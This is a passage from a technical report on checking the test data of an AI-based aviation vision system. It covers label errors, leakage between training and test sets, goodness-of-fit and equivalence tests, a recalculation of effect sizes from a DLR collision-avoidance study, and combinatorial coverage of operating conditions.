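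Flagging a label only when many models disagree with it still produces false alarms. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. An applicant who reviews a model's failures should therefore expect many label errors. But 39% of the images with a clear verdict were labelled correctly, and the 1,892 images contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the set.

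Labels are harder to check in object detection because annotators can overlook an object altogether. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four data sets and tested several ways of finding the errors. The best method, which was also very simple, took the objects that a detector had found but the original annotators had not marked, and ranked them by the detector's confidence. The table gives its results at the threshold that best balanced errors found against false alarms. It shows missing objects as a percentage of the objects originally marked.

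| Data set | Missing objects, all sizes | Missing objects, large and clear | Label errors found | Flags that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 44% | 72% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 51% | 62% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 62% | 43% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 54% | 63% |

The figures for KITTI and COCO are high partly because the original rules let annotators skip some regions or mark groups as one object. The tool is useful for choosing which labels to review first, but it missed between 38% and 56% of the errors, so a lack of flags is weak evidence that the labels are right.

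The applicant should not delete every image a tool flags, because many are difficult but correctly labelled, and removing them would make the model look better than it is. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) describes a procedure for handwriting in which reviewers correct or remove the faulty samples and keep the difficult ones.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, concludes that low-quality relabelling can introduce more errors than it removes. The researchers tested several procedures on pedestrians in KITTI. The quickest asked 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian. It took about 38 seconds of work per box in total and introduced several hundred new errors. The most thorough took about 125 seconds per box.

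A random audit remains necessary because it can reveal faults that nobody programmed a tool to find. In *VERDICT* (2026), a study of software that reads chemical structures from documents, a chemist reviewed 400 randomly drawn labels and found a kind of nonsensical output that the automatic filter had missed. A search for the same fault then turned up 20 cases among 6,320 labels.

### Leakage between training and test data

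Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test data that the model would not have in use. In the simplest form, a test item has a near-duplicate in the training data. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test documents in their collection had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. If a runway model failed on 0.2% of images with such duplicates and 2% of new ones, its measured failure rate on a test set with this mixture would be 1.4%.

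Checksums find exact copies. For near-copies, software computes a short numerical summary of each image, lists the pairs with similar summaries, and compares those pairs in detail. Comparing the labels of duplicates is also a way to check the labels with little extra work. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports groups of duplicate images in which every copy has a different label.

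Images can also share information without being near-copies. ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 X-ray images of 30,805 patients. As Schweighofer and colleagues recount, the developers of a model for detecting pneumonia first split the images at random, with 80% for training. The same patients therefore appeared on both sides of the split, and the model could use features it had memorised from individual patients. When the developers later accounted for patients in splitting the images, the model performed worse.

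A random split of runway images has the same effect. With 100 images per flight, practically every test image would have about 80 training images from its own approach. Removing near-duplicates would not be enough, because the same buildings, lighting and camera would still appear in both sets. The applicant has to assign whole groups of images to either the training set or the test set. EASA's independence requirement does not specify how to group the images, but the choice depends largely on what the applicant claims about the model. Splitting by flight can support a claim about new approaches to airports in the training data, but not one about unfamiliar airports. Comparing the results with those of a split by airport shows how much the model relies on having seen the airport before.

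Preparing the data can also leak information. Schweighofer and colleagues mention scaling the inputs with averages computed from all the data, choosing input features using the test set, and training on records later than the test records. They also want developers to be unable to inspect the test data.

### How many independent images a test set is worth

Splitting by group keeps the test set separate from the training data, but the images within the test set still resemble each other. Suppose it has n images in groups of m, such as flights. Let σ² be the variance of a single result (failure or success), r the correlation between two results from the same group, and assume that different groups are independent. The average of one group then has the variance

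(mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²) / m² = σ²(1 + (m − 1)r) / m

The first term in the bracket comes from the m individual results and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging over all n/m groups divides the variance by n/m, which gives σ²(1 + (m − 1)r) / n. For independent images it would be σ² divided by their number, so the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 100,000 images from 1,000 flights, 100 from each, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 100,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 1,980. Recording more images per flight would hardly help, because the effective size for 1,000 flights cannot exceed 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000. Taking 50 images from each of 2,000 flights would almost double the effective size, to about 3,920, with the same total number of images.

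The relevant correlation, r, is between failures on images from the same flight rather than between the images' pixels. If the overall failure rate is p and one image fails, another image from the same flight fails with probability p + r(1 − p). With p at 1% and r at 0.5, that is about 50%. The applicant can estimate r from the test results, but the estimate is poor when failures are rare, and r cannot be estimated when there are none. In either case, the cautious choice is to assume r = 1 and count each flight as one observation.

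Flights to the same airport may not be independent either. Suppose the 1,000 flights went to 10 airports, 100 flights to each, and results from different flights to the same airport have a correlation of 0.05. Each image's result then has a correlation of 0.5 with those of the 99 other images from its flight, and of 0.05 with those of the 9,900 images from other flights to the same airport. The divisor rises from 50.5 to 545.5, and the 100,000 images are equivalent to about 183 independent ones.

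## Testing whether each parameter follows its expected distribution

Once the records are sound, the applicant can compare the recorded values of each parameter with its target distribution. The standard tools are goodness-of-fit tests, which calculate how often chance alone would produce a mismatch as large as the one observed. But an assessor needs to know whether the mismatch is small enough to accept. Almost any data set will fail a goodness-of-fit test if it is large enough and pass if it is very small.

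### Counting in bins: the chi-squared test

The distance to the runway should be uniformly distributed between 500 metres and 6 kilometres. If the applicant divides this range into five equal bins, each should contain 200 of 1,000 independent test images. The observed counts in this table are invented.

| Distance | Expected | Observed | (Observed − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.6 km | 200 | 230 | 4.5 |
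| 1.6 to 2.7 km | 200 | 210 | 0.5 |
| 2.7 to 3.8 km | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 3.8 to 4.9 km | 200 | 190 | 0.5 |
| 4.9 to 6.0 km | 200 | 170 | 4.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The chi-squared statistic is the sum of the last column. For k bins with observed counts Oᵢ, target probabilities pᵢ and n images in total,

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ)

If the target is correct, this sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, here 4. It then exceeds 9.49 in 5% of samples, so a value of 10 fails at the 5% level. The p-value, the probability of a sum at least this large when the target is correct, is about 4%.

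The test needs only counts, so it works for categories such as wet and dry runways as well as for numbers. The result does not depend on the order of the bins, so the same five counts in any other order would also give 10. However, a steady shortage of distant images probably matters more than a random scatter.

The result also depends on the bins. *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test*, a page in the online handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives only rules of thumb for choosing them, such as starting with about 2n^(2/5) bins (32 for 1,000 images) and having at least five data points in each. The test is generally most sensitive when all bins are equally likely under the target. Wide bins can hide faults, such as the spike at 9,999 metres that a misread weather code would cause. The applicant should therefore choose the bins before seeing the results.

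### Comparing cumulative shares: Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of values up to x under the target, and Fₙ(x) is the share in the data. For large samples the 5% critical value is about 1.36/√n, or 0.043 for 1,000 images. In the distance example, 44% of the images lie within 2.7 kilometres, compared with a target of 40%. If the images are evenly spread within each bin, this is the largest gap between Fₙ(x) and F(x). At 0.04 it is below the critical value, so the data pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test even though they failed the chi-squared test.

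The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reacts mainly to differences near the middle of the distribution. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the reason. The variance of Fₙ(x) is F(x)(1 − F(x))/n, which shrinks to zero in the tails, so even a gap that is very unlikely there can be small compared with ordinary gaps near the middle. The Anderson-Darling test compensates by dividing the squared gap at each point by F(1 − F) before adding everything up:

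A² = n ∫ (Fₙ − F)² / (F(1 − F)) dF

Suppose 1,000 images include none from the haziest 4% of approaches, while the other visibilities keep their relative proportions. A random sample of this size would include about 40 such images on average and would practically never include none. The table shows each test's result, ignoring random variation in the rest of the data.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Result |
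|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.040 | 0.043 | Passes |
| Anderson-Darling | 4.7 | 2.5 | Fails |
| Chi-squared, 5 equally likely bins | 6.9 | 9.5 | Passes |
| Chi-squared, 25 equally likely bins | 41.7 | 36.4 | Fails |

*Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests for Assessing Covariate Balance* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated differences between groups. When the difference was near the centre, Kolmogorov-Smirnov was the most powerful test at every sample size. When it was in the tail, Anderson-Darling detected it in 62% of samples with n = 4,000, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov reported a difference hardly more often than it would have if there were none. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) describes a practical case involving FRStat, a program for evaluating fingerprint evidence. FRStat's developers had checked their model of the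 program's scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but an Anderson-Darling test revealed a clear mismatch in the tails.

The Anderson-Darling test is usually the better choice for a numerical parameter because it gives more weight to the tails, which often contain an ODD's most dangerous conditions, such as thick haze or the sun on the horizon. EASA's three examples do not include this test, but they are not an exhaustive list.

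Both tests require a target fixed independently of the data. According to NIST's *Anderson-Darling Test*, the usual Kolmogorov-Smirnov critical values apply only to a fully specified distribution. If engineers estimate the mean and spread of a normal target from the test data, the target fits the data more closely and the data pass too easily. The correct critical values are then much lower. For Anderson-Darling with a normal target, the 5% value drops from about 2.5 to about 0.75.

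### Why large samples fail and small samples pass

Suppose that half of all approaches should come from the left of the centreline, and 51% of the images do. With 1,000 images, the counts are 510 and 490 against an expected 500 each:

χ² = 10²/500 + 10²/500 = 0.4

With a million images and the same split, the counts are 510,000 and 490,000:

χ² = 10,000²/500,000 + 10,000²/500,000 = 400

The 5% critical value for two bins is 3.84 in both cases, so the small set passes easily and the large one fails by a wide margin, although the proportions are identical. The test is right to reject the large set, because a million independent images show that the true share isn't exactly 50%. But no real data set matches its target exactly, and a difference of one percentage point may be harmless.

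Small samples have the opposite problem. Penn State's online statistics course *Lesson 16* tests whether a sample of 53 women and 47 men is representative of a student population that is 60% female. Chi-squared is 2.04, below the critical value of 3.84, so the test does not reject the 60/40 split. The same sample would also pass against any other target share of women from about 43% to 62%, including 50%. These targets cannot all be right, so failing to reject one is not evidence that the sample matches it.

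A test's power is the chance that it detects a real mismatch of a given size. Suppose that 5% of approaches should have reduced visibility, but the applicant's image collection method yields only 3%. A Z-test at the 5% level detects this shortfall only about 15% of the time with 200 independent images, but more than 99% of the time with 2,000. An applicant whose data don't match the expected distribution is therefore more likely to pass a plain goodness-of-fit test by collecting less data. An assessor should ask of any passing result how large a mismatch the test could have detected.

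### Images from the same flight

The p-values above assume independent images. Sun elevation barely changes during one approach, so 100 images from a flight contain little more information about sun elevation than one image. Suppose 1,000 flights should split equally between a higher and a lower elevation band, and 510 fall in the higher band. Chi-squared is 0.4 for the flights. With 100 images per flight, the split becomes 51,000 to 49,000 and chi-squared rises to 40, so the data fail the test.

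Correlation can also make the test too lenient. Every complete approach passes through all distances, so the images spread more evenly over the distance bins than independent draws would. The relevant sample size therefore differs between parameters. It also differs from the effective sample size calculated earlier, which depended on how failures cluster.

In *Goodness-of-Fit tests with Dependent Observations*, Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011) extended the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to correlated data. They showed that correlation reduces the effective number of independent observations, and that no single table of critical values works for every correlated data set. For the stock market returns they studied, the corrected tests accepted the proposed distributions much more often than tests that assumed independence.

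A more practical remedy is the block bootstrap, which estimates random variation by repeatedly resampling whole blocks of successive records. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) tested this on simulated series with seven levels of correlation. The reliability of the p-values depended on sample size and level of correlation, and positive correlation distorted them more than negative correlation of the same strength. For the runway system, the natural block is a flight, or an airport if flights to the same airport resemble each other. An applicant with plenty of flights could instead take one random image from each flight.

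### Measuring the size of a mismatch

An effect size measures how far apart two distributions are, and it does not grow merely because the sample grows. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the target share of bin i and qᵢ is the observed share.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. For bins it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

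TV = ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

In the distance example, total variation is ½ × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.04, so 4% of the images would have to move to other bins to match the target. *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) gives two reasons to prefer this measure: it has a clear probabilistic meaning, and it does not change under one-to-one transformations of the parameter. An applicant would therefore get the same result for visibility as for haze density, provided the bins correspond. Total variation counts every misplaced image equally, so it barely increases when a rare condition is completely missing.

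Cramér's V started as a measure of association in tables of counts. For a comparison with a target it reduces to

V = √(χ²/n) = √(Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ)

V is 0.02 for the 51/49 split, whether there are a thousand images or a million, and 0.10 in the distance example. Dividing by pᵢ gives rare bins more influence than they have in total variation. The total variation distance is at most V/2, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

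V removes the inflation in large samples, but it is still noisy in small ones. Even if the target distribution is exactly right, chi-squared averages k − 1, so V is typically about √((k − 1)/n). For 1,000 independent images in 100 bins, that is 0.31, which would look like a serious mismatch. A large V from a small sample may therefore be due to chance, though a small V from a large sample is informative.

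Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The measure grows quickly when a bin that should contain data has very little, and becomes infinite when the bin is empty. Software therefore replaces an observed share of zero with a small floor value, which affects the result. If p and q were exchanged, an empty bin would add nothing, and any data in a condition that the target excludes would make the measure infinite.

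The next table compares the distance example with a data set that has 100 equally likely bins, where one bin is empty and the data are spread evenly across the rest.

| Measure | Distance example | One empty bin in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Cramér's V | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence, floor of 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence, floor of 10⁻⁹ | 0.005 | 0.15 |

The two data sets have the same V, but their divergences differ by a factor of 16 or 30, depending on the floor. When the mismatch is small and no bin is nearly empty, the divergence is close to V²/2, so it adds little information beyond V.

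### The DLR study

Stefani and colleagues at DLR applied the chi-squared test, KL divergence and V to the 1.97 million rows of simulation data for each of their two collision avoidance networks. Each simulated encounter began about 55 seconds before the two aircraft were closest, and the aircraft with the system manoeuvred at about 30 seconds.

The researchers tested eight parameters. They used a normal target distribution for relative altitude and the aircraft's own vertical rate, where they expected extreme values to be rare, and a uniform target for the other six. The paper does not give the standard deviations of the normal targets. They divided each parameter's values into 100 bins, except for the intruder's speed, for which they used 20 because it varied only between 845 and 868 feet per second. When calculating the divergence, they assigned empty bins a floor probability of 10⁻⁶.

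The chi-squared test rejected every parameter, even time to closest approach in the vertical data, whose distribution was almost perfectly uniform. Its p-value stayed far below 0.05 for every number of bins the researchers tried. They attribute the rejections to the sample size and conclude that the test cannot serve as a criterion for such large data sets.

The p-value would be invalid even with fewer rows, because rows from one encounter follow a single trajectory and are therefore correlated. An aircraft in a steady climb, for example, has almost the same vertical rate in row after row. The number of encounters would be a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of rows.

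The researchers give interpretation ranges for the two effect sizes and stress that these ranges are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits.

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

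To pass, a parameter must first have at least one row in every bin. Both measures must then stay within a tolerance, for which the researchers suggest a rating such as "good" or better. The last column of the results below is this report's own recalculation, explained in the next subsection.

| Parameter | Bins filled | KL divergence | V as reported | V recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude (vertical) | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good | 1.67, fail |
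| Own vertical rate (vertical) | 64.35% | 1.5507, fail | 0.2357, moderate | 2.35, fail |
| Time to closest approach (vertical) | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent | 0.013, excellent |
| Range to intruder (horizontal) | 100% | 0.0236, excellent | 0.0212, excellent | 0.21, moderate |
| Bearing (horizontal) | 99.41% | 1.1164, fail | 0.2782, moderate | 2.77, fail |
| Relative heading (horizontal) | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail | 5.54, fail |
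| Intruder speed (horizontal) | 100% | 0.0444, excellent | 0.0202, excellent | 0.088, excellent |
| Time to closest approach (horizontal) | 100% | 0.0019, excellent | 0.0060, excellent | 0.060, excellent |

Four parameters fail the first step because they have empty bins. The other four pass both steps on the reported values. These ratings apply only inside the ODD. The recorded times to closest approach in the vertical data spanned almost four times the approved range, and the researchers ignored values outside that range when they compared the distributions.

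Data can fill a parameter's bins without following its expected distribution. The relative altitude data spanned 93% of the approved range but clustered near zero. Altitude differences between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet contributed most to the divergence, because the data had far fewer rows there than the target distribution required.

The researchers attribute the gap between the two ratings for altitude, vertical rate and bearing to empty bins, which they say inflate the divergence. Empty bins cannot be the main reason for the gap in bearing, because fewer than 1% of its bins were empty. With the floor of 10⁻⁶, an empty bin in a uniform target of 100 bins adds only about 0.09 to a divergence of 1.12. The bearing data must differ from the target in many other bins as well.

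### Which formula produced the V values

Equation 5 of the paper defines V as √(χ²/n), the formula given above. In the discussion, however, the researchers say they normalised chi-squared by "the sample size and the degrees of freedom". That would make the formula √(χ²/(n(k − 1))), which gives values smaller by a factor of √99 (about 9.95) with 100 bins. The reported values fit this second formula much better.

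The altitude histogram is the first evidence that equation 5 did not produce the reported V of 0.168. If it had, the total variation distance between the data and the target could be at most 0.084. If 90% of the rows lay within 500 feet, at least 82% of the target would then have to lie there too. That requires a standard deviation below about 380 feet and leaves almost nothing beyond 1,500 feet, but the plotted target spreads across the whole range of 2,800 feet in either direction. If chi-squared was also divided by k − 1, equation 5 would give 0.168 × 9.95, or about 1.67. The total variation distance could then be as high as 0.84, which is compatible with the plot.

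Time to closest approach supports the same conclusion. Under equation 5, a V of 0.0013 from 1.97 million rows would mean a chi-squared of at most 3.3. With 99 degrees of freedom, the test rejects only above 123, so it could not have rejected this parameter, yet the paper reports that it did. Under the second formula, chi-squared could be as high as about 330. The plotted density suggests that about 44% of the rows lay within the approved range, which would give roughly 145. The test would still reject at that value, but less decisively than the paper describes.

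The divergences provide a further check, since they should be close to V²/2 for small mismatches. For range, the reported V gives 0.0002 under equation 5 and 0.022 under the second formula, while the reported divergence is 0.0236. For time to closest approach in the horizontal data, the second formula gives 0.0018, and the paper reports 0.0019. The divergence for intruder speed matches neither formula. The bin counts also have an unexplained inconsistency, since a share such as 89.65% is impossible with exactly 100 bins.

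The choice of formula changes several verdicts. Altitude drops from "good" to "fail", and vertical rate and bearing drop from "moderate" to "fail". Their overall outcomes stay the same because all three have empty bins and fail on divergence anyway. Only the overall outcome for range changes. Its V rises from 0.021 to 0.21, which is "moderate", so it would no longer pass if the tolerance is "good" or better. This result is borderline, since range would still pass with fewer than 90 bins.

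The interpretation ranges are meant for equation 5. The researchers adapted them from the psychologist Jacob Cohen's conventions for √(χ²/n), so they do not apply to values whose formula also divides by k − 1. That division makes the fit look better as the number of bins grows, and with 1,000 bins it would shrink the result by a factor of more than 30. An applicant should therefore report the formula, the number of bins and the counts, so that an assessor can recalculate the result.

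The two rating scales also disagree. For small mismatches, the divergence is about V²/2, so a V of 0.10 corresponds to a divergence of 0.005. Yet the divergence scale rates everything up to 0.05 as excellent, and a divergence of 0.05 corresponds to a V of about 0.32, which is rated "poor". This is why the range parameter can be excellent on one scale and moderate on the other. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet linked their scales to the safety relevance of each parameter, which a formal certification argument would require.

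### Equivalence testing

Reporting an effect size does not remove the uncertainty of a small sample. An equivalence test deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the true distribution differs from the target by at least a tolerance ε:

H₀: d(q, p) ≥ ε

H₁: d(q, p) < ε

Here q is the true shares that the applicant's data collection would produce in the long run, and d is any chosen distance. Only data that reject H₀ count as evidence of a match. To pass, an applicant needs a small true mismatch and enough images to demonstrate it.

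With two categories, the applicant computes a 90% confidence interval for the share of one category and checks whether it lies entirely within the tolerance. This leaves at most a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a match. If the tolerance is 3 percentage points around 50%, the interval must lie between 47% and 53%. With 510 of 1,000 images on the left, the interval runs from 48.4% to 53.6%, so the data fail. With the same 51/49 split, about 1,700 images would be enough to pass, and a million also pass. Under the chi-squared test, the set of 1,000 passed and the set of a million failed.

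For several bins, the applicant can calculate an upper confidence bound on the total variation distance. With n independent images in k bins, the probability that the observed shares are a distance t or more from the true ones is at most

(2^k − 2) e^(−2nt²)

For five bins and 1,000 images, this is 5% when t is 0.057. In the distance example, the observed distance from the target was 0.04, so the true distance is at most 0.04 + 0.057 = 0.097 with 95% confidence. The data pass at a tolerance of 0.10 but fail at 0.05. To pass at 0.05 with the same observed shares, the applicant would need about 32,000 independent images.

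This bound is simple but cautious, and it requires many images when the bins are fine. With 100 bins and a tolerance of 0.10, the check would need about 3,600 images even if the data matched the target perfectly. More specialised tests can use fewer. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023) lists tests based on the Euclidean distance, a smoothed version of total variation and several divergences. The smoothing is necessary because those tests require a smooth distance, and total variation has kinks. The paper's own method, a bootstrap for comparing two sets of counts, also works for distances with kinks.

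Tolerant testing has a similar aim to equivalence testing and is easily confused with it. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) analyses tolerant tests, which start from the assumption that the distributions are close but not necessarily equal. This stops large data sets from failing because of trivial differences. But a small data set can still pass because the test lacks power, so a pass is weaker evidence than passing an equivalence test.

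The tolerance should depend on how much a mismatch that large could change the model's failure rate. It may have to be stricter for some bins than for others, since a total variation distance of 0.04 could come entirely from approaches in haze that are missing from the data. EASA wants the applicant to set requirements for a technique before using it, so the applicant should specify the tolerance, distance measure and bins in the test plan.

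### Testing many parameters

An applicant who tests several parameters is more likely to get a false alarm. If the runway data match all four targets and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one parameter fails at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. For the eight parameters in the DLR study, it would be 34%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four parameters and an overall level of 5%, each test uses 1.25%. The risk of at least one false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

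In ordinary goodness-of-fit tests, however, the correction favours the applicant. It lowers the significance level, which makes a mismatch harder to detect, so a data set that fails without the correction may pass with it. The distance example, with a p-value of 4%, fails on its own but passes as one of four parameters. An applicant could even turn a fail into a pass by adding parameters that are certain to match. An assessor should therefore also ask for the uncorrected p-values.

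Equivalence tests avoid this problem. If the applicant claims that all four parameters are within tolerance and requires every one to pass at the 5% level, the risk of wrongly making the claim is at most 5%. This is because the claim is false only if at least one parameter is outside its tolerance, and that parameter has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. No correction is necessary, but the applicant needs more data, because if each parameter has a 90% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all four pass only 66% of the time.

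A correction is still necessary if the applicant uses the four upper bounds together, for example to calculate how far the failure rate could shift. Each bound then needs a confidence level of 98.75% for all four to hold with at least 95% confidence. In the distance example, this raises the bound on the total variation distance from 0.097 to about 0.102, so the data would no longer meet a tolerance of 0.10.

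## Measuring coverage of combinations of conditions

Tests of one parameter at a time cannot reveal a missing combination, such as haze with a low sun. To find such gaps, the applicant has to count the combinations of parameter values in the data. With more than a few parameters, there are too many combinations to cover, so the applicant has to either cover only combinations of two or three parameters at a time or estimate how often the missing combinations will occur in use.

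### Full, pairwise and t-way coverage

If the runway system's ODD grows to ten parameters with five bins each, full coverage requires a record for each of the 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations of all ten values. Pairwise coverage requires only that, for any two parameters, each of the 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of their values occurs in the data. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, so there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 value pairs to cover. They also form 120 groups of three, which gives 120 × 125 = 15,000 value triples.

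t-way coverage is the share of valid combinations of t parameter values that occur in the data. Combinations that the ODD's rules exclude, such as a distance greater than the visibility, do not count. The last column below gives a lower limit on the number of records needed for full coverage, because any t parameters have 5^t combinations of values and each record contains only one of them.

| Values combined | Combinations | Records needed, at least |
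|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 10 (full coverage) | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Pairwise coverage requires few records because each record contains 45 pairs. A set of fewer than 50 well-chosen records, called a covering array, can contain all 1,125 pairs. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, note that the size of a covering array grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But 50 records contain at most 50 × 120 = 6,000 triples, so at least 60% of all possible triples would be missing.

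Lanus and Freeman illustrate the count with four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three features: whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. The features have 12 possible value pairs, of which 10 occur among the four animals, so pairwise coverage is 83%. The missing pairs are hair without live birth, and ocean without live birth. Both occur in nature, the first in the platypus and the second in most ocean fish.

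Data from ordinary operation cover pairs of conditions much more slowly than a covering array does. If two conditions each occur on 1% of approaches and are independent, they coincide on one approach in 10,000. The applicant would need about 30,000 independent approaches for a 95% chance of recording the combination even once. Even at 98% pairwise coverage, the 22 or so missing pairs are therefore likely to be the rare ones. An assessor should ask for a list of the missing pairs as well as the percentage.

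### Whether coverage gaps predict failures

Combinatorial testing comes from conventional software, where most faults reportedly involve only two, three or four interacting components. A fault in a deterministic program appears every time its triggering combination occurs, so a test set that contains the combination once will find it. *TestifAI* (2026) describes the idea that most faults involve so few components as an assumption. It notes that deep learning tests based on this assumption are designed for variety and do not predict how a model behaves when many conditions combine.

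Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to machine learning by comparing two data sets. Their measure, set-difference coverage, is the share of combinations in one set that are missing from the other. For example, a value of 10% for operational data relative to training data means that a tenth of the combinations in the operational data do not appear in the training data.

A gap in the test data leaves some combinations untested, but a gap in the training data can cause the model to fail. Most of the evidence concerns training. Lanus and Freeman describe a classifier of aircraft in aerial images that lost accuracy when it was trained on Southern California and applied to Northern California. It lost none when trained on Northern California and applied to Southern California. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern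 pairs. In another study they describe, retraining with a few images from the new region worked better when developers chose the images to fill missing combinations than when they picked the same number at random.

The effect of a coverage gap is clearest when developers leave a condition out of the training data on purpose. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) did this for a detector of emergency road vehicles. The model trained without tow trucks recognised none of the tow trucks in a special test set. The model trained without haze got 6 of 15 hazy images right and did worse in thick haze than in thin. These small tests each left out a single condition, so they show that gaps can matter but not how often missing pairs of conditions matter.

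Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, measured coverage of pairs of values in images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. Each image had four factors: the digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map that a second network produced by compressing the images. An image counted as covered if all six of its value pairs occurred in the upright images.

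| Rotation | Accuracy | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Upright pairs missing from rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

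At every rotation the network did worse on uncovered images, so coverage helped to identify the difficult ones. But at 90 degrees the network also failed on 79% of the covered images. The share of rotated pairs that never occurred in the upright data stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, although this share is the figure an assessor would naturally ask for. Only the reverse measure in the last column tracked the fall in accuracy. The researchers also report that the correlation disappeared when they left out the map region, the only factor that depended much on rotation. Coverage can therefore flag only conditions that the parameters capture.

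The evidence from other data is less convincing than it looks. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) split the test records of six small data sets into correctly and incorrectly classified groups and compared how many of the training data's combinations each group lacked. The groups differed for almost every data set and classifier, and differed more when the classifier was more accurate. The sizes of the groups could explain much of this. One data set describes 569 tumours by ten features in five bins, which gives the same 1,125 pairs as the example above. A classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 9 of 114 test records wrong, and nine records can contain at most 9 × 45 = 405 pairs, so the misclassified group would lack more combinations even if the errors were random.

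The number of times a combination occurs matters too. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that a learned model adjusts its weights through repetition, so one occurrence in the training data may have no noticeable effect. In a pilot study with classical algorithms, they found that uneven counts could raise or lower performance and adding data did not always remove the effect.

Finally, some parameters do not affect a model's results. Lanus and Freeman describe a procedure that removes one combination from the training data, trains a new model, and compares its results on test images with and without that combination. For satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, biome (the type of natural environment) and hour of day affected both false alarms and missed aircraft. Season affected only missed aircraft, and the camera's maximum tilt from the vertical affected neither. An applicant could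 use such experiments to decide which parameters need fine bins, although each removed combination requires training another model.

### The DLR completeness study

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, published by the DLR group in April 2026, aims at full coverage. The researchers first shrink the space of combinations and then require at least one record in every combination that is left. Their method has five steps:

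1. Grouping merges related parameters. For example, the type and the intensity of precipitation can become one parameter, as long as the merger doesn't hide a distinction that affects safety.
2. Dependency analysis separates relationships that follow from physics from those that engineers can only estimate from data.
3. Constraints remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. A physical relationship gives an exact limit. An estimated one only shows that a combination is improbable, and removing it on those grounds requires the authority's consent.
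4. Binning divides each parameter, with finer bins where small changes affect safety more.
5. Coverage testing counts the filled combinations and lists the empty ones, which engineers turn into new simulations. They repeat this until coverage reaches 100%.

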